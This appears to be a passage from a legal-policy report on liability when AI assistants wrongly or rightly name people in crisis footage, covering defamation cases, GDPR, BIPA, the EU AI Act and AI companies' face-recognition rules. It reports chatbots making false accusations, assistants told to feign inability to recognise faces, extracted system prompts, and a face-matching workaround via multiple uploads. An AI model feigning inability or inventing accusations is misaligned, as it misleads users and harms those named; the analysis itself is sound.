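| Separate public-interest defence | No | Yes | Yes, in most states |

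England introduced the serious-harm test in 2013. Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI*, expects a claimant to struggle if an assistant tells one person something that person doesn't believe. She also says it is unresolved who counts as the publisher of an AI-generated statement. A public Grok reply on X is easier to sue over than a private chat.

The company could not defend itself by saying that the roofer's name was already all over X. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in Lachaux v Independent Print (2019) that a defendant can't use other publications of the same accusation to argue that the claimant had no reputation left to harm. The roofer would still have to show how the assistant's own answer harmed his reputation, or was likely to harm it.

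The English public-interest defence protects someone who reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest. Judges look at what the publisher knew and checked. A newspaper editor can explain the decision to publish to a court, but nobody at an AI company decided anything about the roofer. The company might argue that it had reasonable grounds for letting its assistant answer such questions in general. I doubt this would satisfy a court if the assistant had checked only the number of posts.

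Australia introduced a similar defence and its own serious-harm test in 2021. One of the earliest complaints about a chatbot also came from Australia. ChatGPT described Brian Hood, a mayor in Victoria, as an offender in a bribery scandal when he had in fact been the whistleblower. He sent OpenAI a formal notice in 2023 but did not sue.

Jess Asato, a British MP, is suing Grok's developer, SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), in London over sexualised images that users made of her with Grok. Her case concerns privacy and data protection, not defamation. According to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), the company argues that reasonable viewers would recognise the images still online as fictitious, and that it did not determine what users typed. Neither argument would help much if an assistant gave a wrong name, because a fluent "yes" about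 a real roofer is plausible and the model wrote it, even if a user's question prompted it.

### What American courts have decided about AI

OpenAI won the first big American case. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about gun rights, and ChatGPT falsely told him that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Riehl already knew about the lawsuit and found within an hour and a half that the summary was wrong, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025).

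The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three separate grounds. It found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating actual facts. It also found that Walters had not shown negligence, let alone the actual malice that a public figure must prove, and that he had no damages to recover. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that the court, in its analysis of fault, gave OpenAI credit for its extensive efforts to reduce such errors.

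The first and third grounds would be harder to apply to the roofer. Riehl could check the summary against what he already knew, and he never published the accusation. Someone who asks an assistant about a stranger in a clip usually has nothing to check the answer against and may post it right away.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has had more success against Google, but only because his case is at an earlier stage. He alleges that Google's AI falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge denied Google's motion to dismiss the claim. As Adams explained in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the court had to assume that his factual allegations were true and decide only whether he could possibly win. Google had also accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that an AI output can be defamatory.

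That low bar helped Starbuck. His evidence of a large audience was a reply from Google's own AI that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, a number the chatbot may well have invented. Google objected that Starbuck could not accuse the AI of habitually making false statements and then rely on its output, but Adams left the point until the two sides had exchanged evidence. Starbuck had settled an earlier suit against Meta.

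Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may have the strongest evidence of harm. Google's AI falsely said that the state's attorney general had sued the company. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they had cancelled contracts after seeing such claims in Google searches. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal judge found that Google had missed the deadline for moving the case to federal court, so the case returned to state court without a decision on liability (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Few people misidentified by a crowd could produce a customer who left because of an AI's answer.

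Battle v. Microsoft comes closest to the problem of mistaken identity. Microsoft's Bing mixed information about Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with information about a convicted terrorist who had a similar name. A court sent the claim to private arbitration in 2024 because Battle had accepted Microsoft's terms of service. A person whom an assistant misidentifies may likewise have given up the right to a public trial when they opened an account.

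The law professor Eugene Volokh had counted nine American lawsuits of this kind by June 2026 (*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In the two newest, the plaintiffs complained that an AI had overstated allegations in genuine documents, a familiar kind of claim against newspapers. No American ruling so far has made an AI company pay for naming the wrong person in crisis footage.

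### The German injunctions

German courts have moved faster, partly because a claimant there can get an order to stop a statement without proving that anyone was at fault. In August 2025 Grok told a user on X that Campact, a campaign group, drew heavily on federal money. Campact denied taking any, and xAI gave the court no evidence that it did. In LG Hamburg (2025), the Hamburg regional court ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court reasoned that users would treat Grok's posts as factual because Grok described them that way. It also held that xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on its own account. Grok's posts naming people in crisis footage appear on the same account.

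A Munich court went further on 28 May 2026, in a case about Google's AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026). Two publishing companies had found that searching for one of their brands with the German word for "scam" produced an answer beginning "Ja" ("Yes"). Google's AI had confused them with other companies. The court treated the answer as Google's own statement, citing its affirmative opening, its new wording and structure, and Google's control over the algorithm. The court gave the most weight to the fact that the overview made connections that none of the linked pages contained.

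That last point often doesn't apply to a wrong name in a crisis, because the posts an assistant finds do contain the false accusation. The Munich judgment therefore strongly supports liability when an assistant invents a link between a person and a crime, but supports it somewhat less when the assistant repeats a rumour. The court's other reasons would still apply to an answer that opened with "yes".

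The injunction is not final, and Google said it would appeal, Connor reports for the broadcaster DW. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, places the injunction in a line of German cases on AI output. The most important of the others may be a ruling by a higher court in Hamm on 12 May 2026. That ruling rested on unfair-competition law and can be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Claimants may struggle to enforce foreign judgments in the United States, where a 2010 statute bars courts from recognising foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American free-speech protections.

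### Does Section 230 cover generated text?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service or its users as the publisher of information that someone else provided. X is therefore not liable for a user's false post, and neither, generally, is another user who reposts it. The protection does not apply when the defendant is responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

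Most of the argument is about whether an AI company creates what its model writes. Companies may say that a chatbot only remixes information from other people. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* replies that this argument should fail when the false information didn't exist before the chatbot produced it, and borrows Volokh's point that human writers also rearrange words they have encountered elsewhere. Another possibility, raised in Reason, is that the chatbot is a separate speaker and the company only carries its words. Volokh objects that the injured person would then have nobody to sue.

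Section 230 is harder to apply to a misidentification in a crisis than to an invented embezzlement claim, because someone else usually did provide the false name. Courts have long protected automated excerpts. In O'Kroley v. Fastcase (2016), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 covered a Google search snippet that put a man's name beside words about indecency with a child, which came from a different case on the same page. An assistant that quotes a post word for word and links to it is doing much the same thing. A paraphrase is less like the snippet, and an assistant that reads thirty-one posts and writes "Yes, that is him" has added its own conclusion. I think a court would probably hold the developer responsible for that conclusion.

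Google did not raise Section 230 among its three arguments in the Starbuck motion. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230's protection to generative AI at the dismissal stage. A company may therefore have to pay for exchanging evidence even if it eventually wins.

### Disclaimers and notice

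A general warning that the assistant makes mistakes helped OpenAI a good deal in the Walters case, but so did Riehl's own experience with ChatGPT. Google also relied on its disclaimers in the Starbuck case, but Adams would not consider them yet because nothing in the record established what they said or which users had seen them.

The Munich court was less sympathetic to Google's argument that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. It answered that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse the person who made it. It compared the overview to a front-page headline that makes sense by itself, and found no warning in the text that the content might be unreliable. It also pointed out that an overview would be of little use if everyone had to check every link. For the roofer, a sentence in the answer saying that nobody has confirmed the name seems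 much more useful than a standing notice at the bottom of the screen.

Telling the company about the error matters more. Starbuck's lawyers wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements in his claim came after that. Adams held that the letters could help prove actual malice if they identified the false statements and reached the people responsible for fixing them. Volokh similarly argues in Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* that a company could be liable for a knowing or reckless falsehood if it learns that its software regularly repeats a specific false claim and doesn't take prompt, reasonable steps to stop it.

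Complaints can work too slowly to prevent harm. The Munich publishers complained to Google on 2 February 2026 by letter, email and online form, and Google asked for more information 22 days later. In the Nowak case, one of the wrongly identified officers had received death threats by the day after the footage came out. A rule that starts with a complaint would have protected him only against later repetitions of the error.

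The roofer could claim negligence even if nobody had complained to the developer about that particular name. He could argue that the developer already knew, from Utah, Sydney and Southampton, that assistants repeat false names after attacks, and that withholding names in such cases was an easy precaution. The company would reply that every assistant makes some errors and that it had worked to reduce them, a defense that succeeded in Georgia. The roofer's argument is more specific than Walters's because it identifies a kind of question that assistants predictably get wrong and a practical way to handle it. No court seems to have tested this argument.

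### Three answers about the roofer

If the assistant wrongly says "Yes, that is [name]," the company has few good defences. In the United States, it would mostly have to contest negligence and harm. It could also invoke Section 230, but it is doubtful that the law would protect it. In England, the person named would not need to prove negligence, so the company would have to dispute that the answer caused serious harm or that the company published it. A German court could order the company to stop making the false identification even if it had taken all reasonable care.

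Under the repetition rule, writing "Users on X say it is [name]" usually doesn't make the answer safe, even when users did say it. English judges look at the accusation being repeated, and the Munich and Hamburg orders forbid spreading the false claims as well as asserting them. Attribution helps most in the United States, where it makes the answer more like other people's content and so more likely to fall under Section 230. The source also matters. "Police have named [name]" can attract the privilege for official reports if it is accurate, but a report of what thirty-one strangers on X said has no such privilege. If the assistant mentions the name only to pass on a denial, as in "some users have named him, but police say he was not involved", the answer as a whole clears him and is unlikely to defame him.

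An assistant that gives no name normally defames nobody, but a description can also identify someone. If a firm has four roofers and the assistant says "The attacker seems to be one of the roofers at this firm", each of them might have a claim because the group is so small. The assistant can avoid this by saying that the clip shows a man in a green jacket and that police have named nobody.

A company that cared only about lawsuits would give this last answer far too often, even when the name was well established. The roofer can sue over a false "yes", but a user who doesn't get the name has no claim in defamation.

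## What do privacy and face recognition laws forbid, even when the name is right?

Suppose an assistant correctly names the woman who shouted at the attacker from the station steps. She has no defamation claim, because the answer is true, but she may still object to how the assistant obtained her name or to its sharing it. Separate laws cover obtaining a name and sharing it. In Europe, a company may break the law by running her face through a search engine, even if it never shares the result. In England, publishing the name of someone who has reported a rape is usually a crime, even if the publisher learned the name lawfully.

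### When a photograph becomes biometric data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK keeps in a similar form, covers any information about an identifiable person. A still of the woman is therefore personal data. It also becomes biometric data when software measures her face and produces a template that can single her out, because the GDPR defines biometric data as the product of "specific technical processing" of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms their unique identification.

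Article 9 then forbids using the template to identify her unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, which a woman filmed by a stranger has not given. Another covers data that she has "manifestly made public" herself. A portrait on her employer's website probably doesn't qualify, since publishing a photograph is different from publishing a face template. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) take a similar view of consent. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explains that people who post pictures on social media do not consent by doing so to being included in a face recognition database.

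An assistant that finds a person's name in a caption avoids the biometric rules but not the rest of the GDPR. The company running the assistant still needs a legal basis for using the name, most likely a "legitimate interest" that the person's interests don't outweigh. Suspects get extra protection, because Article 10 restricts the use of data about criminal offences, and British law extends this to alleged offences.

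The GDPR exempts a user who asks out of private curiosity, but not the company that answers. The user can lose the exemption by posting the name. In Lindqvist (2003), the EU's Court of Justice refused a similar exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public web page. People who post footage to inform the public may instead qualify for the exemption for journalism. In 2019, the same court held that this exemption might cover a man who filmed police officers in a Latvian station and put the video on YouTube. It would be harder to apply to an assistant that names someone to satisfy one user's curiosity.

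### The Illinois act

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 9, and the state law that companies fear most is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) lists fingerprints, voiceprints and face scans among the identifiers the act covers. A private company must tell people in writing and get their written release before it collects a face scan. The act excludes photographs, but several courts have let people sue over face scans that companies made from photographs.

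Anyone whose scan a company took unlawfully can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose. In April 2026, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, limited damages in older pending cases to one recovery per person instead of one per scan. The totals can still be very large. Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, reports that a class action against Apple can proceed. At $5,000 each, $32.5 billion would cover 6.5 million people.

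The act covers the scan and the data it produces. An assistant that reads the woman's name in a forum thread has not scanned her face, so she would need a different legal claim.

### What the EU AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act forbids companies from marketing or using AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage". CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* gives the example of a company that collects millions of social media photographs without consent to train face recognition models. A user who saves one clip from the station is not scraping images to build a face recognition database.

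The AI Act's limits on live face identification in public places apply to the police, not to people who use a chat assistant. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the rule covers "real-time" systems used for law enforcement. A person who uploads a clip at home that evening is neither enforcing the law nor identifying anyone in real time. The Act also exempts individuals from the obligations it places on users when their activity is purely personal.

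A 2026 amendment changed some of the Act's dates but left the scraping ban in force. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and postponed many of the duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software for identifying people remotely by their biometric data. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the group of systems that includes this software.

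Since 2 December 2026, the amendment has also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A general-purpose assistant can fall under these bans if it foreseeably produces such material and its developer has not taken adequate precautions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) suggests training models to refuse and filtering their output. EU lawmakers can therefore require an assistant to refuse a kind of request, but they have not done so for naming strangers.

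### Clearview AI and PimEyes

Clearview AI, an American company, has collected tens of billions of face images from public websites. A customer uploads a photograph, and the software returns similar faces with links to the pages they came from. Its American customers are now government agencies and their contractors, because a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union barred the company from giving private parties access unless it complied with the Illinois act.

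A separate class action against Clearview remains open. The proposed settlement would have given the people in Clearview's database a payment equal to a 23% stake in the company, split into ten shares for each Illinois resident, five for each resident of California, New York or Virginia, and one for each person elsewhere. On 13 July 2026, the Seventh Circuit threw out the settlement in *In re Clearview AI* (2026) because nobody representing the one-share group had agreed to that split. The judges did not object to the settlement leaving Clearview free to continue its business.

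In Britain, the dispute is still about whether the law applies to Clearview. The Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, fined the company £7.5 million in 2022. A foreign company can fall under the GDPR if its work relates to monitoring people's behaviour in the country. The Upper Tribunal said in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) that automated collection and storage can count as monitoring even if no human is watching. Clearview could also be covered because its clients did the monitoring.

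The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026 and does not seem to have given judgment yet. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's argument that it does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. Clearview also relies on its work for foreign police, but the campaign group Privacy International replies that this brings no exemption, according to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026). Even if Clearview loses, a lower tribunal must still decide whether the fine was justified. The outcome matters less to the companies behind popular assistants, because the GDPR also applies to foreign firms that offer services to people in the UK.

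Elsewhere in Europe, Clearview has acted as if it can ignore fines. The French regulator fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it $33.7 million in 2024. Its lawyer responded to the Dutch fine by saying that Clearview has no customers or place of business in the EU, according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024). In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb turned to criminal law, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*.

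PimEyes matters more to someone with a clip from a riot, because anybody can use it. noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes* describes a person's July 2020 complaint to the Hamburg data protection authority, which took more than five years to decide. The authority considered PimEyes unlawful but only sent the company an "information letter", on the grounds that PimEyes was in Dubai and did not answer enquiries. kantorkel's *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance* (2026) reports that the complainant sued the authority on 30 April 2026. According to noyb, the authority could freeze the company's funds in Europe or order its service providers to delete data.

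A user in Hamburg can therefore still search for the woman's face at little risk from the regulator. An AI company that connected its assistant to PimEyes would run a much larger risk, because regulators know where to find the company and it has European revenue to lose.

### Can a model break these rules without a face database?

A general-purpose model might name the woman from the picture alone. It would convert the image into numbers, but it would not look up a template stored under her name. It is unsettled whether the biometric rules cover this.

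The GDPR's definition of biometric data supports covering a model that reliably names a person from her photograph. The definition doesn't mention a database. It depends on whether technical processing of her features allows someone to identify her, and such a model does that. If the law required a stored template, a company could avoid it by replacing its face gallery with a neural network that did the same job. In a joint opinion in December 2024, European data protection authorities also rejected the idea that training automatically makes data anonymous. They said this depends on how likely it is that someone could get personal data back out of the model.

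But Article 9 applies only when the purpose is to identify someone. A model processes a face in much the same way whether the user asks about the woman's coat or her name, and describing the coat identifies nobody. The AI Act is narrower still. According to Osborne Clarke's text, it defines biometric identification as comparing a person's data with the data of people "stored in a database", and a model has no entry for the woman that anyone could look up or delete. In 2024, the Hamburg authority argued that large language models do not store personal data.

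The scraping ban may cover the pictures used for training even if it does not cover the model. Captain Compliance's *The EU AI Act’s Ban on Facial Image Scraping* notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, a database need only be usable for face recognition for the ban to apply. Millions of scraped portraits with names in their captions could arguably qualify. But the guidelines exclude systems that scrape faces to build image-generating models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so scraping faces for training is not always illegal under the Act.

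American cases point both ways too. In Zellmer v. Meta (2024), a man without a Facebook account sued because Facebook had computed a "face signature" from friends' photographs of him. A federal appeals court ruled against him because that signature could not identify him. By that reasoning, the law might cover the numbers a model computes from a face only if the model can name the person. But Amazon is being sued over a tool that shows shoppers how products would look on their faces, although the tool does not need to identify them. The Seventh Circuit let the shoppers sue as a group but did not decide whether Amazon had broken the law (Duane Morris, *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class*, 2025).

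The case for applying Article 9 is strongest when a user asks "Who is this?" and the model answers from the face, because the purpose is plainly identification. The AI Act's scraping ban applies less clearly to the model itself. A company can avoid most of this uncertainty by preventing its assistant from naming private people based on their faces.

### When a true name is still private

In Bloomberg v ZXC (2022), the leading English case on naming suspects, the UK Supreme Court held that suspects generally have a reasonable expectation of privacy about a criminal investigation until they are charged. One reason was that many people take an investigation as a sign of guilt, despite the presumption of innocence. Judges must still weigh the suspect's privacy against the publisher's freedom of expression. In this case, Bloomberg had obtained a British agency's confidential letter to a foreign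 government and reported in 2016 that the agency was investigating a businessman, who had not been charged. He sued over his privacy instead of claiming that the story was false, and he kept the £25,000 that a lower court had awarded him.

This protects people in crisis footage less than it may seem to, because the ruling concerned information about an investigation, not behaviour in a public street. In an earlier case, JR38 (2015), police in Northern Ireland had given newspapers pictures of a 14-year-old at a riot so that readers could help identify him. Three of the five Supreme Court judges thought he had no reasonable expectation of privacy there, and all five found the publication justified. The police had published his face but not his name. An assistant that says "police are investigating [name]" before any charge therefore takes a clearer legal risk than one that describes what the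 man in the green jacket did. The risk of correctly answering "Who is he?" is somewhere between the two.

American law gives publishers of true information far more protection. A trainee reporter at the Florida Star, a Jacksonville weekly, copied a rape victim's full name from a report the sheriff's department left in its press room. The newspaper printed it, although state law made that illegal. A man then phoned the victim's mother and threatened to rape her daughter again, and the victim moved house. A jury awarded the victim $100,000, but the US Supreme Court overturned the award in Florida Star v. B.J.F. (1989). It held that when someone publishes lawfully obtained, truthful information on a matter of public significance, a state may punish them only to serve "a state interest of the highest order".

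The woman on the steps would therefore probably lose in most American courts, because her name is no secret and the attack is news. How someone got the name can still matter. In Bartnicki v. Vopper (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call, partly because he had played no part in recording it. A similar argument might protect an assistant that repeats a name from a user's unlawful face search, but it could not protect one that ran the search itself. It is also unclear whether a chatbot's words count as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that they do at an early stage of a case against Character Technologies.

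### Children and victims of sexual offences

Some people have a right to anonymity without a judge having to weigh the interests in each case. In England and Wales, someone who says they are the victim of a sexual offence has anonymity for life, even if a jury acquits the accused. The law also bans publishing any detail likely to lead the public to identify them, so an assistant could break it by giving a victim's workplace and age without a name. Ordinary users can break it too. In 2012, a court in Wales ordered nine people to pay £624 each to a woman they had named online after a footballer's rape trial.

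The ban covers communication "addressed to the public at large or any section of the public". Grok's public replies on X clearly qualify. A single private chat probably does not, although a prosecutor could argue that an assistant addresses the public if it gives the same name to everyone who asks.

In England and Wales, the ban on naming children involved in a case is automatic in youth courts, but in an adult court a judge has to order it. Child suspects have less protection before they reach court, because the government has never brought into force a 1999 provision that would have covered them. The judge who let the press name the Southport killer, who was days from turning 18, said that continued secrecy would allow others to spread misinformation.

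American newspapers can often name children too. In Smith v. Daily Mail (1979), the Supreme Court held that West Virginia could not punish two newspapers for naming a 14-year-old accused of shooting a classmate. The papers had learned the name from witnesses, police and a prosecutor.

An assistant often cannot tell that one of these bans applies. It can't tell from a face in a clip that the person is 17, and posts that name someone in breach of a court order seldom mention the order. When a name circulates on social media but every established newspaper leaves it out, the assistant has reason to be wary, because a ban may exist.

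### The duty to be accurate

The GDPR also helps people whom an assistant misidentifies. Companies must keep personal data accurate and take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase mistakes without delay. The innocent roofer could complain to a regulator about a false "Yes, that is him" without proving that it hurt his reputation, so he could complain even if the assistant had wrongly called him a victim. An answer such as "thirty-one posts name him" is harder to judge. The count may be right, but accuracy under the law depends on the purpose for which the data is used, and the user wanted to know who attacked somebody.

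Two complaints by noyb show how hard it can be to correct false information about a person. In 2024, noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. The second complaint, in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT about himself. ChatGPT falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, and included true details such as his home town. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer told the story, but noyb argued that the false data might remain inside the model.

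### Ordering a model to change

A British lawsuit over Grok may show whether a court will order a developer to change what its model produces. Jess Asato, an MP, is suing Grok's developer, xAI, after X users began generating sexualised images of her in January 2026. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* reports that she holds the company responsible for the published images and for how it designed, trained and instructed Grok. Her claim relies on several articles of the UK GDPR, including those on biometric and other sensitive data, the right to object, and the duty to build data protection into a product.

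Besides damages, Asato has asked for an order that the company delete every copy of the images and adopt "effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok can neither generate images of her nor train on her data. Section 167 of the Data Protection Act 2018 allows a court that finds a breach of someone's data rights to order the company to take particular steps or to stop doing something. In its defence of 29 October, the company denied that she was entitled to such an order, according to Claims Journal. Slaughter and May's *Who answers for AI* says the case raises fundamental questions about developers' liability for what their products generate. The court has not yet answered them, but in March a court in Amsterdam barred Grok from making such images in the Netherlands.

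Someone whom an assistant keeps linking to a clip could try the same route. They might rely on the right to object if the name is right, or the duty of accuracy if it is wrong. Asato's case also shows that this route is slow, since a court has still not ruled almost eleven months after the images appeared. An order like this could do little on the first evening of a crisis, but it would be more useful to someone whose name still comes up a year later.

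The court would also have to word its order carefully. Deleting the name from the model's training data would achieve little if the assistant could find it again by searching the web. Blocking the name altogether would be more effective, but it would affect everyone who shares the name. By late 2024, users had noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answer when it was about to write certain names, including Brian Hood's, the Australian mayor it had falsely described as an offender. For Christi Hill, such a block would also stop the assistant from telling users that she was not one of the officers in the Nowak footage. An order that forbade the assistant to say she was there but let it repeat her denial would protect her better.

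## What do AI companies tell their assistants to do?

An AI company can avoid much of the legal uncertainty about faces by forbidding its assistant to name anyone from a picture. OpenAI did this in September 2023, when it released GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepted images. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on the model, GPT-4V had to refuse to say who was in a user's picture or whether two pictures showed the same person, even if the person was famous.

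### What OpenAI measured in 2023

OpenAI reported that GPT-4V refused more than 98% of requests to identify people and that its accuracy at naming them was 0%. The test pictures of public figures came from research collections of celebrities and members of Congress. For private persons, OpenAI used photographs of its own employees.

The model could have given names and still scored 0% accuracy, because a wrong name scores zero just as a refusal does. At a refusal rate of 98%, GPT-4V would have answered 20,000 of every million requests to identify someone. Some of those answers might have been harmless descriptions and others wrong names, but OpenAI didn't publish the split.

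The accuracy figure is least informative about private persons. In July 2023 the New York Times, citing an OpenAI researcher, reported that the model could recognise Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, but not other people who worked there. Testing with the employees' photographs could show whether GPT-4V refused to answer, but the model already had little ability to name the people in them.

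In the invented station case, the test is like a user uploading only the still and asking who the man in the green jacket is. OpenAI did not report how GPT-4V responded when a caption named one of the roofers, when a web search turned up thirty-one posts, or when a user asked, "Is this [name]?"

OpenAI recognised that words and pictures can be harmful in combination. It trained GPT-4V to refuse prompts in which, for example, a picture of a knife replaced part of a violent question. A request to confirm that a still shows the roofer is similar, because the name and the still are each harmless until the user combines them. OpenAI also ran text-reading software on uploaded images to stop users from getting round its filters with a picture of a forbidden question. A caption with a false name contains no forbidden request, so it would probably have passed that check.

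A model that refused every request would have had a perfect score on the 2023 test of faces. OpenAI's 2024 test of voices, for a model called GPT-4o, was more informative because it also measured over-withholding. OpenAI wanted the model to refuse to identify a speaker by voice, but still to name the person who first said a famous quotation. GPT-4o refused 98% of the requests it should have refused and answered 83% of those it should have answered. Naming the source of a quotation, rather than identifying a voice, is much like naming someone from a caption rather than a face, because the words are evidence of a name whatever the speaker sounds like.

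In April 2025, OpenAI again tested whether its models would identify people in pictures, this time with o3 and o4-mini, and again reported high refusal rates. A refusal rate for pictures shown without other information still doesn't measure how often an assistant repeats a wrong name it found by searching.

### Telling the assistant to seem unable

A company that forbids naming also has to decide what the assistant should say instead. In unpublished instructions that users extracted from ChatGPT, OpenAI told the model to say it did not know who people in pictures were, even if they were famous, and to ignore names in image descriptions. Anthropic's face-blind prompt of 2024 was similar. It let Claude discuss a person the user had named, but never confirm that the person was in the image.

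An assistant that pretends not to recognise people protects privacy quite well, because its answer is the same whether or not it recognises someone. But the answer is untrue when the assistant does recognise them, and it could mislead a user who takes "I don't know" to mean that the assistant tried to identify the person and failed. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Feigning an inability to recognise Barack Obama seems inconsistent with that title. Answering "I don't name people from their faces" protects the person equally well without misleading the user.

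Similarly, ignoring captions stops the assistant from using correct ones as well as from repeating false ones. A user who uploads a newspaper page with a captioned photograph of the prime minister can already see the name. The assistant could instead tell the user that the caption gives a name and where the caption comes from.

### Is a name private information?

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) made privacy one of its "root" rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override. The assistant must not give out "private or sensitive information about people", and what counts as private depends partly on context. The examples under the rule involve phone numbers, email addresses, home addresses and social security numbers, but not faces in pictures.

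A name is usually less private than any of these. The roofing firm publishes its employees' names, and the assistant could properly list them for someone with a leaking roof. In one of OpenAI's examples, the assistant correctly provides contact details for estate agents, and refusing on privacy grounds would be an error. The roofer would want the link between his name and the clip kept private. The word "context" could be read to protect that link, but a model trained on the published examples would have to infer this.

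OpenAI argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. That should include the roofer, even if he has never used ChatGPT. Currently, he couldn't tell from the published rule whether an answer that named him broke it.

OpenAI's rules are clearer about text that the user already has. The assistant may translate, summarise or reformat personal data that a user provides directly, such as an alumni directory, because this reveals little that the user could not already see. By the same rule, it could translate a post that accuses the roofer, as long as it added nothing, but it could not fetch the post from a link. This seems reasonable for a translation, but the reasoning fails if the user then asks whether the post is right, because a "yes" would tell them something new even though they already had the name.

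The October 2025 version comes closest to addressing misidentification in a list of general risks, where OpenAI warns that the assistant might make a false and damaging statement about someone, which could then spread on social media. Its suggested remedies include expressing uncertainty. That would help somewhat, but people in Boston passed on a name given with caveats almost as readily as one given without them.

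OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the change as a way to help models use good judgment where their instructions do not explicitly cover a situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in practice. OpenAI's explanation of what root rules are for now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information. OpenAI has also told the model not to get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. An assistant that is not allowed to match a face itself would presumably break that instruction by sending a still from the footage to a face search site such as PimEyes.

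Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. One difficult case is when thirty-one posts name a man but the police do not. A worked example with a clip, a rumour and no official confirmation would probably help people in crisis footage more than another phone number would.

### Anthropic's shorter rule

A single line in Anthropic's image guide, listed among the model's limitations, bans Claude from naming people in images. The guide covers every model from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2. The line makes no exception for public figures, so read literally, it requires Claude to refuse to name even a president in a captioned photograph.

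The rule is strict about names, but it does not mention matching faces without naming anyone. Claude accepts up to 20 images in one message, so a user could upload the station still with portraits of the firm's four roofers, ask which portrait shows the same man, and then read his name off the firm's website. OpenAI's 2023 rule expressly covered comparisons like this. Anthropic's separate usage policy may also cover them, because it forbids people to misuse biometric data without permission, including through face recognition. Claude cannot generate or edit images, so nobody could use it to invent a face for a masked man, which users did with Grok in the Minneapolis case.

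Anthropic also trains Claude on a constitution, published in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules. The constitution lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response as a policy for all of them. It adds that some requests may be too dangerous to grant even if only one sender in a million would do harm. That reasoning supports withholding the name of the woman on the station steps from everyone who asks, even if the model is sure of it.

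The table compares the texts that deal most directly with pictures or personal data. "Silent" means the text gives no instruction on the point.

| | GPT-4V rules (2023) | OpenAI's rules on personal data (October 2025) | Claude's system prompt (2024) | Anthropic's image guide (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The face alone | Refuse | Silent | Refuse | Refuse |
| Public figures | Refuse | May share information that is generally public; silent on pictures | Refuse | Refuse; no exception |
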